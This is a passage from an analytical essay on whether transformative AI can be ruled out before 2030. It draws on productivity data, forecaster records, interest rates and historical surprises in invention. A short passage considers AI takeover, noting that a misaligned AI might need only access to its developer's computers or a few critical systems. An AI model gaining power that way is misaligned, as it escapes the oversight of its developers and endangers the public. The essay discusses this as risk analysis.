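The slow tasks limit how far output can rise, but the speed of deployment determines how fast it grows. Automating half of all work would produce an ordinary boom if it took 20 years and close to explosive growth if it took three. The growth would end once companies had finished automating that work. To keep output per worker growing at 30% a year for a decade, AI would have to take over about 93% of today's work. Even one year of such growth would require AI to free 23% of all working time.

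Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of software engineers' work, so automating all of it would make them at most 1.5 times as productive. He doesn't think AI has shortened the rest, which includes working out what customers need, testing, maintenance, and understanding the code well enough to take responsibility for it. Those parts may even be growing as code becomes easier to produce.

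The calculation also assumes that people whose tasks disappear move to the remaining tasks. If they lose their jobs and nobody hires them, the company makes the same number of products with half the staff. Output per worker still doubles, but the economy doesn't grow. Rapid automation could therefore reduce employment long before it raised total output.

Companies can raise this limit by changing the mix of tasks. Factory owners got the most from electricity after redesigning their factories, and a new company built around AI might need far fewer meetings and approvals than an old one. The limit also rises steeply as AI's share of the work nears 100%. Going from 90% to 95% doubles it from 10 times to 20.

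Physical and legal delays are harder to avoid. Clinical trials often take 10 to 15 years, as Narayanan points out, so a drug discovered in 2027 would normally reach patients between 2037 and 2042. Robots, power plants and chip factories also take time to build, however good the designs are.

### Productivity, jobs and revenue in 2026

American economic statistics for 2026 look ordinary. Nonfarm business productivity rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports faster growth in that quarter alone, at an annual rate of 3.6%. The other three quarters must have averaged about 1.6%, and a single quarter can easily be that far from the average by chance. In manufacturing, the rate for the quarter was only 0.3%.

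The labour market doesn't look as if machines are replacing people on a large scale either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) reports that unemployment was 4.0% in November, down from 4.5% a year earlier. Employers cut a net 6,000 jobs that month, which is close to zero for an economy the size of the US, and the share of the population in work had barely changed since January.

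The pattern is similar in individual occupations. About a decade ago, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that almost no radiologists would be left within five years, but their numbers have grown, partly because cheaper scans increase demand. Narayanan and his colleagues also examined companies that had blamed AI for software engineering layoffs and found that all of them were under financial pressure. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), his remarks to a conference of historians in November, Lee Vinsel called the adoption of generative AI so normal that it is boring.

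AI companies' sales seem to be growing unusually fast. Anthropic's annualised revenue, its current sales scaled up to a full year, rose from about $100 million in 2023 to about $30 billion in the spring of 2026. That is a 300-fold rise in three years, or nearly sevenfold a year. Customers who use AI every day are unlikely to be that wrong about its value, though some are surely still experimenting.

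Both sets of figures can be right because $30 billion is only about 0.03% of world output. Even if customers gained six dollars for every dollar they paid, their gains would be less than 0.2% of world output, too little to stand out in national statistics. But if Anthropic's revenue kept growing sevenfold a year, it would pass $1 trillion by the spring of 2028 and approach $10 trillion a year later. This is not a forecast, since very few companies of Anthropic's size have kept up anything like that rate, but it shows how quickly an effect too small to measure could become one that everybody notices.

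Adoption is also very uneven. In OpenAI's research organisation, AI agents already work more hours than people do, but one such company hardly affects a national average for adoption.

### What weak productivity figures can show

Some sceptics conclude from ordinary productivity figures that AI is far from human ability. They argue that paid work is a better test of intelligence than any benchmark, and that if AI could do what people do, it would be replacing workers or making them much more productive, which they say it isn't. The boldest put the chance of AGI within seven years below 0.1%.

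It is reasonable to prefer evidence from real work over benchmarks. The claim that AI doesn't raise productivity is harder to defend now than in 2025, when METR's first trial found that AI slowed experienced developers down. The argument's main weakness is its assumption that the effects of a capable AI would quickly show up in national statistics.

The argument from slow deployment conflicts with any argument that assumes productivity figures closely track AI's abilities. If organisations need decades to absorb a new technology, the figures are weak evidence of what AI in laboratories can do. They can track ability closely only if deployment is fast, and then a highly capable AI would transform the economy soon after it appeared. A sceptic can use either argument, or both at reduced strength, but can't rely fully on both.

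How much warning the figures give depends on how fast AI's contribution to the economy grows. Assume that this contribution multiplies by *g* every year. The amount that AI adds to yearly growth then multiplies by *g* as well, and the time it takes to go from one percentage point, about the smallest effect that would stand out, to 30 points is

warning time in years = log 30 / log *g*

| Yearly growth in AI's contribution | Warning time | When one point should appear for AI to add 30 points in 2029 |
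|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.9 years | 2024 |
| 3 times | 3.1 years | 2026 |
| 7 times | 1.7 years | 2027 |
| 10 times | 1.5 years | 2027 |

AI could have contributed half a percentage point of the past year's 2.1% productivity growth, and perhaps a whole point if productivity would otherwise have grown unusually slowly. Still, the 2.1% figure is evidence against the slower routes to explosive growth by 2029, which should have produced a visible effect by now. It is little evidence for or against a route on which AI's contribution grows sevenfold a year. The statistics for 2027 and early 2028 will test that route. If productivity growth is still near 2% in 2028, AI's contribution would have to grow about thirtyfold within a year for explosive growth to arrive in 2029.

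These warning times apply only to transformative AI defined by growth. Productivity figures are much weaker evidence about AI capable of taking over. Suppose someone starts with a 30% chance that such AI arrives by the end of 2029, and expects ordinary productivity figures today in 90% of the worlds where it does and 95% of the worlds where it doesn't. Seeing ordinary figures should lower their estimate only to 29%. For explosive growth, they might expect ordinary figures today in just 40% of the worlds where it arrives in time, and their estimate would then fall from 30% to 15%. Getting from 30% to 0.1% takes evidence that is over 400 times more likely if transformative AI doesn't arrive in time than if it does, which productivity statistics can't provide under either definition.

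### Which kinds of transformation a lag can exclude

Slow deployment can nearly rule out explosive growth across the whole economy before 2030. AI able to do most work would have to exist by about the end of 2028, and companies would then have to reorganise around it within a year. If the first has a 20% chance, and the second has a 10% chance given the first, the chance of both is 2%. With the same 20%, getting below 1% would require the chance of such rapid reorganisation to be below 5%. The slow adoption of electricity supports a low estimate, but companies have never adopted a technology that could do most of the reorganising for them.

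The same lags make it very unlikely that AI will have left half of all people permanently unemployable by then, since that half would have to include people in physical jobs all over the world. But they don't rule out AI that is *capable* of doing most jobs, which is all Karnofsky's longer definition requires.

A doubling in the rate of technological progress falls in between. Medicine would speed up slowly because it depends on clinical trials. Software, mathematics and chip design could speed up faster because researchers can test many ideas on a computer.

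The lag between building a model and using it is close to zero inside AI laboratories. Developers can use a new model in their own work, which is largely coding, before anyone else and without waiting for customers or a regulator. Narayanan considers recursive self-improvement achievable in the lab, and denies only that it would immediately put people elsewhere out of work. A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would therefore be consistent with nearly everything he and Kapoor predict about the wider economy until then.

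Attackers can cause harm with AI without waiting for organisations to adopt it, as Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* in May 2026. Their case against panic about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and on how well society prepares. Their original essay left out military AI because it involves classified capabilities and different pressures. A government might accept risks that a hospital would not if it feared falling behind a rival.

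Slow adoption gives some protection against takeover, since an AI that few organisations trust with important systems has fewer ways to gain power. But a misaligned AI would not need wide adoption, and might need access only to its developer's computers or a few critical systems. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control of AI because poorly controlled AI is too error-prone to make business sense, and because regulators can require human control. Their argument depends on incentives and security, and would have to hold in 2027 as much as in 2040.

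## Whether forecasters and markets can supply the confidence

Most people can't judge for themselves how fast companies will adopt AI or how much computing power a transformative system needs. They could instead use estimates from forecasters with good records or investors with money at stake. To rule out transformative AI in the next three years this way, they need a source that assigns a low probability to that period specifically and is reliable about probabilities that low.

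### The panel's date of 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records on short-run questions in forecasting tournaments). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system that a company kept for its own use wouldn't count, however capable.

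The institute asked how likely it was that more than half the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI existed, and when this would happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement and, assuming agreement, a 25% chance that it would come by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The 2050 median therefore assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying these conditional probabilities by 80% removes that assumption, which moves the median to about 2057 and lowers the chance of AGI by 2039 to 20%.

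The published results include no probability for 2030, so anyone who wants one has to guess the shape of the early part of the distribution. Spreading the 20% evenly over the 13 years to 2039 gives a probability of between 5% and 6% by the end of 2029. Fitting a bell curve on a logarithmic scale of years to the 2039 and 2050 dates gives about 1.5%. The same answers can therefore narrowly miss a 5% lower bound or come close to a 1% one, depending on an assumption the experts never made.

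A median also hides disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that differences between experts accounted for about half of the total variation in their forecasts. If one expert in ten gives a 30% chance of arrival by 2029 and the rest give 1%, the median is 1% but the average is almost 4%.

The same survey had a question closer to the definition of transformative AI. Experts gave an average probability of 35% that by 2040 AI would be at least a "technology of the millennium", comparable to agriculture. That is well above the 20% for AGI by 2039. Some experts may expect AI to transform the world without meeting the definition of AGI, though part of the difference may come from comparing an average with a median.

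*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. This is the chance of a disaster happening, so the probability of AI that *could* take over must be higher.

People who rely on forecasters also have to choose which ones to trust. Sarma and colleagues report that by 2025 the expected wait for AGI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, had fallen from 50 years to five, even under definitions that include robotics. Anyone who prefers the panel's 2050 to Metaculus's 2030 needs a reason, and finding one takes some of the judgement they had hoped to leave to the forecasters.

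### Forecasting what a panel will think

The indirect wording has led to misreported results before. In 2025, the institute described three scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for "rapid" progress, and the report at first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

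*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the pseudonymous writer titotal, shows why the probability of rapid progress differs from the probability that the panel chooses "rapid". Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks the panel would recognise it 90% of the time and would wrongly report it 20% of the time if progress were slower. Their probability that the panel chooses "rapid" should be 21% + 15%, or 36%. The institute had instead asked for a share of votes, which isn't a probability. At least one superforecaster admitted to answering the wrong question.

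The institute corrected its report but defended the method, arguing that in 2030 it can check a forecast of what the panel will think, whereas people may still disagree about which scenario came true. titotal accepted this as a reason to include such questions, but wanted the institute to ask for experts' own probabilities as well. Yarrow Bouchard, who first spotted the error, also complained that even the "slow" scenario was ambitious. That scenario had household robots loading dishwashers by 2030, but Metaculus forecasters didn't expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032.

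The 2026 question about AGI asks for a probability, which removes the worst of the confusion, but small probabilities are still easily distorted by the chance of a mistaken ruling. Someone who gives AGI a 1% chance of arriving by 2030, and sees a 2% chance that the panel would wrongly declare it had, should answer about 3%, mostly because of doubts about the panel. If the panel were slow to agree, it would date AGI's arrival too late.

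The format of a question can matter even more. When researchers asked members of the public to give the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When they asked for it as "1 in X" and gave examples of rare events, the median was 1 in 15 million.

### Forecasts that were too slow

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 experts and superforecasters, and 38 of its questions now have answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that, on four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The largest miss was AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

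The same superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed, while the experts gave 9%. Suppose someone relying on the superforecasters starts out thinking it equally likely that their low probabilities about AI are right and that the true chances are five times as high. The Olympiad result favours the second view by 5 to 1, so that person should raise the 1% to a little over 4%.

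*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored more recent forecasts, including Todd's own. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had done better but still expected it to be too slow. In March 2025, Todd had published a case for AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype, but he had underestimated progress too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* also reports the result for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems.

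| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most panelists: about 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Passed in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
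| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | Median expert: 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |

The programming result is less dramatic than it looks, because 33% meant solving five of 15 problems. The forecasts also concern the fields where AI has advanced fastest. For the wider economy, most forecasters correctly expected little effect on output or employment by now. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, one superforecaster compares AI capabilities to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly. People who think this way can badly underestimate the models and still be right about the economy.

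The largest error was in mathematics, where researchers' median forecast was about 28 years too late. Todd reports that in December 2024, over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions with a prize of a million dollars each. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-made solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day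 in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel did better. In *Wave 2* (2025), conducted in August and September 2025, its experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The 10% forecast wasn't absurd, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. Some members had given low answers because a solution must stand for two years before anyone can win the prize, a rule unrelated to AI's ability.

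Others had argued that language models couldn't produce deep new ideas without an entirely different design. This necessary-condition argument failed within about fifteen months. People now make similar arguments about open-ended research, and the sceptics' mistaken confidence about mathematics is a reason to discount those arguments somewhat. Those arguments may still be right, since research directions are much harder to score than proofs.

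### Forecasts that were too early

Forecasters don't always underestimate technology. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the true figure was 0.01 million. AI researchers haven't always expected progress too late, either. In a 2016 survey, they predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* found that their median dates looked about right.

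The heads of AI companies have often predicted advances too early. Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, Dario Amodei expected in early 2025 that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts Musk's prediction as a miss, along with Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code in 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Of the five settled predictions on its list, only the one about an Olympiad gold medal came true. The site picks the loudest claims, so its list isn't a fair sample of forecasts.

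Employees can be just as optimistic. *2025 in AI predictions* graded a prediction that gave a 60% chance of an OpenAI model solving a Millennium problem in 2025. It was wrong by less than a year, while the researchers' median was wrong by 28 years.

Todd thinks company leaders were only a little too optimistic. His rule is that what they expected in six months took between six and 18 months. If their longer forecasts also took one to three times as long as predicted, the AI Amodei describes would arrive between about the end of 2026 and the end of 2033. Nobody has tested the rule over such periods, and these leaders use their predictions to raise money. But even a large discount for hype doesn't show that this AI will arrive after 2029.

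Daniel Kokotajlo has moved his forecasts both earlier and later. His median for AGI was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, and about 2030 by that November. By early 2026 he was forecasting the arrival of an automated coder, which is AI so good that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for programming. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) describes the next change.

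| When he made the forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
| November 2025 | AGI | About 2030 |
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The change in April had two main causes. New measurements had persuaded Kokotajlo that the time horizon was doubling every four months instead of every 5.5. He was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and now thought an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of one year instead of three. On its own, the faster doubling would have shortened any remaining wait by 27%. The lower requirement would have removed another 1.6 doublings, or about six months. Lowering the requirement was a judgement about what the job involves, and another good forecaster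 might not have made it.

It is sensible to update on evidence, and the AI Futures Project had said it would revise its forecasts in either direction. But someone who took Kokotajlo's median in November 2025 as a date before which nothing much would happen would have had to abandon that assumption within months.

Forecasters can also overcorrect. When Cotra revised her January forecast in March, she guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of 2026. By November the best models had reached about one work week, so with a few weeks left in the year, her new guess looks too high by about a factor of two.

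Most large surveys, however, have only moved their dates earlier. The researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between surveys taken a year apart, according to Sarma and colleagues. A well-calibrated forecaster shouldn't be able to predict which way their next revision will go. If a panel keeps revising its dates earlier, someone relying on its forecast can reasonably shift its most recent date earlier without waiting for the next survey.

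### Accuracy next year and beliefs about 2030

So far, the evidence does not show that the forecasters who do best on short-run questions expect transformative AI sooner or later than the rest. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores 421 people, half of whom expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Their median forecasts for 2025 were very close on FrontierMath (40%, against an actual 40.7%), too high on a software test (88% against 81%) and far too low on AI companies' revenue ($16 billion against $30 billion). People who expected such machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later.

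People with different timelines can agree about benchmarks. Ege Erdil puts full automation decades away mainly because he thinks benchmarks measure little of what matters, not because he expects scores to stall. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-run questions was likewise almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-run risks. The individual forecasters there also failed to beat a simple algorithm that continued the current trend.

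AI forecasters are now another possible source of confidence. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the best of them equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of ten professionals is still ahead, but by a margin too small to be significant. Nobody yet knows how quickly the AI forecasters' accuracy falls as questions become more unusual, and the arrival of AGI has no past cases for an AI or a person to learn from.

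### What interest rates could reveal

Investors lose money when they are wrong, so their beliefs might be more trustworthy than survey answers. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that if investors expected transformative AI soon, real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should already be high.

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today, and more reason to borrow. People who expect to be dead have no reason to save either. In both cases lenders become scarce, and borrowers have to pay them more. The standard formula is

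*r* ≈ *ρ* + *γg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is impatience (including the chance of dying before one can spend the money), *g* is expected growth in consumption, and *γ* measures how much people dislike uneven consumption over time. If *γ* is 1 and people are certain that consumption will grow 30% a year instead of 2%, the interest rate rises by 28 percentage points. Share prices are harder to read, because AI would raise profits but higher interest rates would make future profits worth less today, and extinction would make them worth nothing. Chow and his colleagues preferred interest rates because the prospect of either a good or a bad outcome raises them.

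One analysis concluded from low real yields in 2023 that markets weren't expecting transformative AI in the next 30 years. It also compared countries and found that higher expected growth goes with higher long-term real rates, which answers economists who doubted the link.

Interest rates are much less informative about small probabilities. If growth jumped to 30% a year from the start of 2030, then by the end of 2036, when a ten-year bond bought now would mature, people would be consuming about 5.5 times as much as they would with 2% growth. A given payment would therefore matter to them only 18% as much. A 5% chance of such a jump would make the bond worth about 4% less today, which would add only 0.4 percentage points to its yearly yield.

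| Probability | Rise in the ten-year real yield from a growth explosion | Rise from extinction before the bond pays out |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
| 5% | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| 14% | 1.2 points | 1.5 points |
| 30% | 2.8 points | 3.6 points |

Other things move interest rates by more than this. The yield on ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds rose by about 2.5 percentage points in 2022, when the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation. At the end of 2025 it was a little under 2%, about the same as in the mid-2000s, which would suggest that AI was adding nothing. But it was also about 1.4 points above the 2010s average, which would fit a 16% chance of a growth explosion if AI were the whole cause. Government borrowing could explain the rise just as well. A yield of 5% or more without high inflation risk or a financial crisis would be a much clearer signal.

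Interest rates might also stay low even if investors expected transformative AI. Workers who fear losing their jobs may save more, and so may people who think that owning capital will matter more once machines do the work. Few investors can afford to bet against government bonds for years. Chow and his colleagues replied that investors wouldn't have to wait for AI to arrive, since they would profit as soon as others came to share their view. That is true, but they could run out of money before that happens.

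AI share prices show that investors expect AI to be very profitable. Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion in October 2025, at more than 50 times its profits over the previous year. If 25 times is an ordinary price, investors were expecting those profits roughly to double, which wouldn't require AI to transform the economy. The institute's experts also expected modest growth. In late 2025 they forecast that the value of leading AI companies per employee would rise by only about 40% by the end of 2030, and panelists disagreed about whether current prices were a bubble.

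### How much a borrowed probability should count

Crowds of forecasters are generally well calibrated. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about a million resolved questions and contracts, in which forecasts mostly matched how often events happened. But forecasts in some of the most consequential areas were systematically biased, and forecasts of AI progress have been clearly biased in recent years.

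How much a panel's low probability should lower someone's estimate depends on how likely the panel would be to give a low probability even if AGI were coming. Suppose that if AGI won't arrive by the end of 2029, the panel has a 95% chance of giving a probability below 5%. For that forecast to lower an estimate from 30% to 5%, the panel must have only a 12% chance of giving it if AGI will arrive by then. Experts would therefore have to give a higher probability almost nine times in ten when AGI was three years away. The same panel gave AI only a 10% chance of solving a Millennium problem by 2027, about a year before AI solved one. If experts would give a probability below 5% half the time when AGI was coming, their forecast would lower a 30% estimate to 18%, and Ord's 14% to 8%.

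Ordinary interest rates are weaker evidence. Suppose rates would have an 80% chance of looking ordinary if a growth explosion were three years away, and a 95% chance otherwise. Seeing ordinary rates would then lower a 30% probability of that explosion to about 27%. Ordinary rates provide almost no evidence about an AI that could take over but that investors haven't heard of. Forecasters and investors also rely on the same news and the same arguments about chips and adoption, so anyone who has already counted those arguments should give panels and markets even less weight.

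Someone with no estimate of their own can reasonably start from the panel's, which gives 5% to 6% by the end of 2029 if the probability is spread evenly across the years. A bell curve gives less, but the experts who disagree with the median and the recent run of underestimates are both reasons to go higher. Someone relying on the panel could therefore defend a probability of 5% to 10% for AGI as the panel defines it. Lowering that to 1% would require better evidence than the panel has.

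## The argument that surprise cannot be excluded

Some people think no panel or trend could justify putting an early arrival at 1%, because great inventions have surprised even their inventors. The best-known version of this argument is Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 essay on why AGI has no "fire alarm". He was answering people who thought it too early to work on AI safety and who implied that they would start once AGI looked close. Yudkowsky replied that nothing short of AGI itself would ever convince everyone. As a case against ruling out an early arrival, his essay comes down to four claims:

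1. People facing an ambiguous danger look to one another, so a group can stay calm when each member alone would act.
2. Leading scientists and inventors have thought a breakthrough decades away, or impossible, two or three years before they achieved it, and everyone else knew less than they did.
3. Researchers judge the distance to AGI by how hard it would be to build with today's tools. But tools improve so fast that one graduate student can do in a week what the whole field could barely do about five years earlier.
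4. Nobody knows which abilities have to come before AGI, or how long before, so no missing ability proves that AGI is far off.

The evidence about groups comes from an experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. If students in groups of three had acted independently, someone should have reported it in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Someone reported it in only three of eight groups, according to the discussion of Katja Grace's *Beyond fire alarms* (2021).

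Later research mostly supports the finding. Barleben and O'Mahony, in *Bystander Effect*, describe a 1981 review in which people helped in emergencies about 75% of the time when alone and less than 53% of the time in groups. But the effect depends on who else is there, and some groups make people more willing to step in.

All this is a good reason not to be reassured by AI researchers' apparent calm, but it has no bearing on when AGI will arrive. Grace also doubts that real fire alarms work as Yudkowsky supposes. In a filmed rerun of the experiment, people sitting with unconcerned actors stayed put even while an alarm rang. She thinks people usually come to worry about a danger gradually, as they did about the ozone hole, while evidence builds up and a few of them risk embarrassment. Someone estimating a probability can update on the evidence without waiting for everyone to agree about it.

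Yudkowsky argues that nobody can name a reliable sign that AGI is near. As evidence, he describes a question he once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked for the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, one named a robot that could unload a dishwasher without breaking anything. Another named a score of 80% to 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences that require common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. At the time, programs scored 50% to 60%.

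Models passed 90% in 2019, soon after the two years ended. Robots have taken much longer, and Metaculus forecasters have put a reliable household robot as late as 2032. So the researchers could set short lower bounds on particular abilities, even when the question caught them unprepared, but they had no way to turn those into a lower bound for AGI.

### What the inventors believed

Yudkowsky writes that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away. Accounts of the remark differ, and in one he says a thousand years. He said this on the way home from testing a glider that had produced a third of the lift the brothers expected and had swung the wrong way when he tried to turn. He was expressing discouragement more than making a forecast, but he was badly wrong. The brothers flew 852 feet in December 1903 and could fly 24 miles by 1905, according to *How The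 Airplane Learned To Fly* in Invention & Technology.

Most people found out much later. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, *Scientific American* did not write that there could be "no further doubt" of the Wright brothers' claims until May 1908.

The nuclear cases are less clear. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting useful power from atoms "moonshine". He was right about the methods of the time, which used more energy than they released. That same month, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each split atom releases particles that split others.

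When Szilard raised the idea of a nuclear chain reaction with Enrico Fermi in early 1939, Fermi replied "Nuts!" He then explained that he meant it was a remote possibility, about 10%, according to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. Yudkowsky describes this as 90% confidence that a chain reaction was impossible. That reading of the number is fair, but the story comes from Szilard's memory, and nobody had yet measured how many neutrons a splitting uranium atom releases. Fermi later recalled that slightly more or fewer neutrons could have decided whether a chain reaction was possible. Within weeks, both men had detected the neutrons and were taking the idea seriously. Yudkowsky also believed that Fermi had later said nuclear power was fifty years away, but admitted that he had lost the source.

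Szilard himself is a better example, because he believed in the chain reaction more strongly than anyone and still gave up on it just as it became feasible. He had spent years looking for an element that could sustain one, and on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent because he couldn't make it work. Early in January he learned that chemists in Germany had split uranium.

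The table shows how each man would have done if he had said only that success would not come within three years.

| Who and when | What he thought | What happened | Right about three years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilbur Wright, August 1901 | Flight was 50 or 1,000 years away | First flight, December 1903 | No |
| Rutherford, September 1933 | Atomic power was "moonshine" | Chain reaction, December 1942 | Yes |
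| Szilard, December 1938 | He couldn't make a chain reaction work | Chain reaction, December 1942 | Yes, by 11 months |
| Fermi, early 1939 | A chain reaction had a 10% chance | Chain reaction, December 1942 | Yes, by 10 months |

Three of the four would have been right, though two only narrowly. All four would have been right about effects on the world, since the first atomic bombs came in 1945 and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in 1919. Yudkowsky also picked these cases because they were surprises. He accepts that many people have said "fifty years" and been right, but nobody has counted the right and wrong predictions, so we can't tell from these cases how often confident experts are wrong. But the cases show that an expert's failure to see how to do something is weak evidence that nobody will do it soon.

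### A cheaper method or a hidden model

A new training method could make AGI possible with far less computing power than today's models use. Cotra's lifetime anchor is based on an estimate that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations while growing up, which is less than a thousandth of the computation in this year's largest training run. If someone found a way for software to learn as efficiently as a child, a thousand H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed could train it in about two weeks. Limits on chip supply could not then rule out AGI within the next few years, and inspectors looking for huge data centres would miss the training run.

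A supposed limit in physics failed this way. Physicists took a theory from 1957 to mean that no material could superconduct (carry electricity without resistance) above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found an unexpected kind of ceramic that superconducted at about that temperature, and a year later a related ceramic did so above 90 kelvin.

Such a leap in AI may be unlikely in any given year. The design that lets a child learn so quickly took hundreds of millions of years to evolve, and researchers may need a huge search of their own to match it. The largest algorithmic advances so far have also taken a lot of computing power to find. But a thousandfold saving in computing power would be only three years of ordinary progress if algorithms improve tenfold a year, and a little over six years if they improve threefold. A discovery could therefore upset a forecast for 2029 without being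 unprecedented.

The public could also be surprised if the important work is secret. In *Fermi on Chicago Pile-1*, Fermi recalled that he, Szilard and others agreed privately in 1939 to delay publishing their results. That agreement soon broke down, but wartime secrecy replaced it. Most people learned that nuclear weapons were possible when they read about Hiroshima.

AI companies have internal models stronger than any the public can use. If public models are six months behind and the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the best internal model has about three times the time horizon of the best public one. The lag also shortens the period that evidence from public models can rule out. If some ability always appears exactly two years before transformative AI, its absence from public models in December 2026 rules out arrival only until June 2028, rather than December 2028, because internal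 models could have gained the ability six months earlier.

A delay of this size weakens a lower bound but does not invalidate it. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up rose only slightly when METR included the company's internal models. Secrecy also matters little if transformative AI is defined by economic growth, since nobody could hide a tenfold acceleration of the economy.

### The same argument in 1960

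Almost everything in Yudkowsky's essay was already true in 1960. Nobody knew how many discoveries AGI would take, famous scientists had recently misjudged nuclear power, and there was no agreed sign that AGI was far off. Anyone who concluded from this that AGI was likely within three years would have been wrong, both then and in every three-year period since, up to 2025.

Yudkowsky could fairly reply that he never called AGI likely. He argued that nobody could be confident it was far away, and perhaps nobody in 1960 should have been. But "cannot be excluded" describes a 20% chance as well as a one in a million chance, and the argument applies to 2059 as well as to 2029. It is useful here only if it includes a probability.

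The simplest way to estimate the probability that AGI arrives within three years is to assume that it has the same chance of arriving every year and that nothing reveals the year in advance. If that chance is 2% a year, the probability of three years without AGI is 0.98³, or about 94%, so AGI has about a 6% chance of arriving in that time.

| Chance each year | Chance within three years | Median wait |
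|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 693 years |
| 0.33% (1 in 300) | 1% | 208 years |
| 1% | 3% | 69 years |
| 2% | 6% | 34 years |
| 5% | 14% | 14 years |

If transformative AI has a 2% chance of arriving each year, the median arrival date is 2061, which is later than most forecasters expect. Even then, the chance that it arrives before 2030 is more than 5%. For that chance to be 1% or less, the yearly chance would have to be no more than about 1 in 300.

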